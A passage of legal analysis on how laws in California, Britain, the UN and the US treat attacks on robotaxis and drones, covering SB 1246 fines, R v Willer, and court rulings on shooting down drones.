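A newer California law, SB 1246, could put companies under pressure to get stopped cars moving. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the penalties apply after a car has been in the way for more than 30 minutes. *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that they can reach $10,000 and that companies will have to provide stronger operator support from 2028. An attacker could cause such a delay by slashing tyres, and fining the company would be unfair if its staff had responded quickly. Half an hour is long enough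 to check under a car before moving it, though, whereas a two-minute limit might have encouraged the kind of haste that made the Cruise crash worse.

The UN regulation on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, has probably not taken effect yet, because the treaty behind it gives countries six months to object after the UN notifies them. The United States doesn't belong to that treaty, so the regulation won't bind an American robotaxi company at home. Like California's rules, the regulation is mainly about the car's own driving and its failures. Its drafting notes, for example, discuss leaving the parking brake on, which is sensible after a power failure but doesn't help a rider who needs to get away.

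Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations, and the government aims to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027. The Act requires ministers to set safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard doesn't mention attacks, but it raises the question of what a careful driver would do during one.

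In the English case *R v Willer* (1986), a gang of youths surrounded a car and threatened the driver, who escaped by driving slowly along the pavement. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for reckless driving because the jury should have been allowed to consider whether he had acted under duress. British regulators could reasonably conclude that a careful automated car should sometimes mount a kerb to escape, but the case doesn't support letting it hit anyone.

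Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 already covers many attackers. Anyone who gets onto a vehicle on a road without lawful authority or reasonable cause commits an offence. The men who did backflips off Waymos in San Francisco would have broken this law if they had done so in Britain, even though they left no visible damage.

### Shooting at a drone

US federal law may punish an attack on a drone much more severely than an attack on a delivery robot. Under section 32 of the federal criminal code, anyone who wilfully destroys an aircraft can go to prison for up to 20 years, but in 2015 it was unclear whether this applied to drones. The Volokh Conspiracy's *He had a right to shoot at this drone* quotes Froomkin and Colangelo, who note that the code defines an aircraft as any "contrivance" designed to fly, which, read broadly, would include a model helicopter. But they think it highly unlikely that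 Congress, when it passed the original law in 1956, meant to punish people with up to 20 years in prison for breaking a model aeroplane.

The broad reading is now stronger. In 2012 Congress defined an unmanned aircraft as a kind of aircraft, and the FAA regulates drones on that basis. Section 32 also specifically covers civil aircraft used in federally regulated commerce, which describes a delivery drone far better than a hobbyist's drone. Even so, a 20-year sentence for a single hole in a cargo compartment seems very unlikely.

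State courts have disagreed about shooting drones. A Kentucky judge dismissed the charges against William Merideth because at least two witnesses had seen the drone below the tree line, which she considered an invasion of privacy. A small-claims court in California ruled against a man whose son had shot down a neighbour's drone, and held that it didn't matter whose land the drone was over. Froomkin (2015), in *Drone Shooting in the News*, thinks it does matter and the shooter should pay if the drone wasn't over his land.

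Froomkin and Colangelo would give people fairly broad rights to protect their privacy, because a spying drone will be gone before anyone can get a court order. Ryan Calo is more cautious, saying in Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?* that a person would probably need to face a physical threat, or perhaps a threat to property, to destroy a drone without fear of a counterclaim. Zhu and colleagues agree that American common law hasn't yet accepted invasion of privacy as grounds for self-defence. Even Froomkin and Colangelo think people in a city are never justified in shooting down a drone merely for flying over their land, because the shot or the wreckage could hit a neighbour.

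They also want every mobile robot to carry lights, markings and a registered identity that reveal whether it has a camera. A resident who could see that a drone was only delivering food would have a much weaker excuse for shooting it. Since 2018, federal law has banned people from flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without the FAA's permission, even to defend the drone, with fines of up to $25,000.
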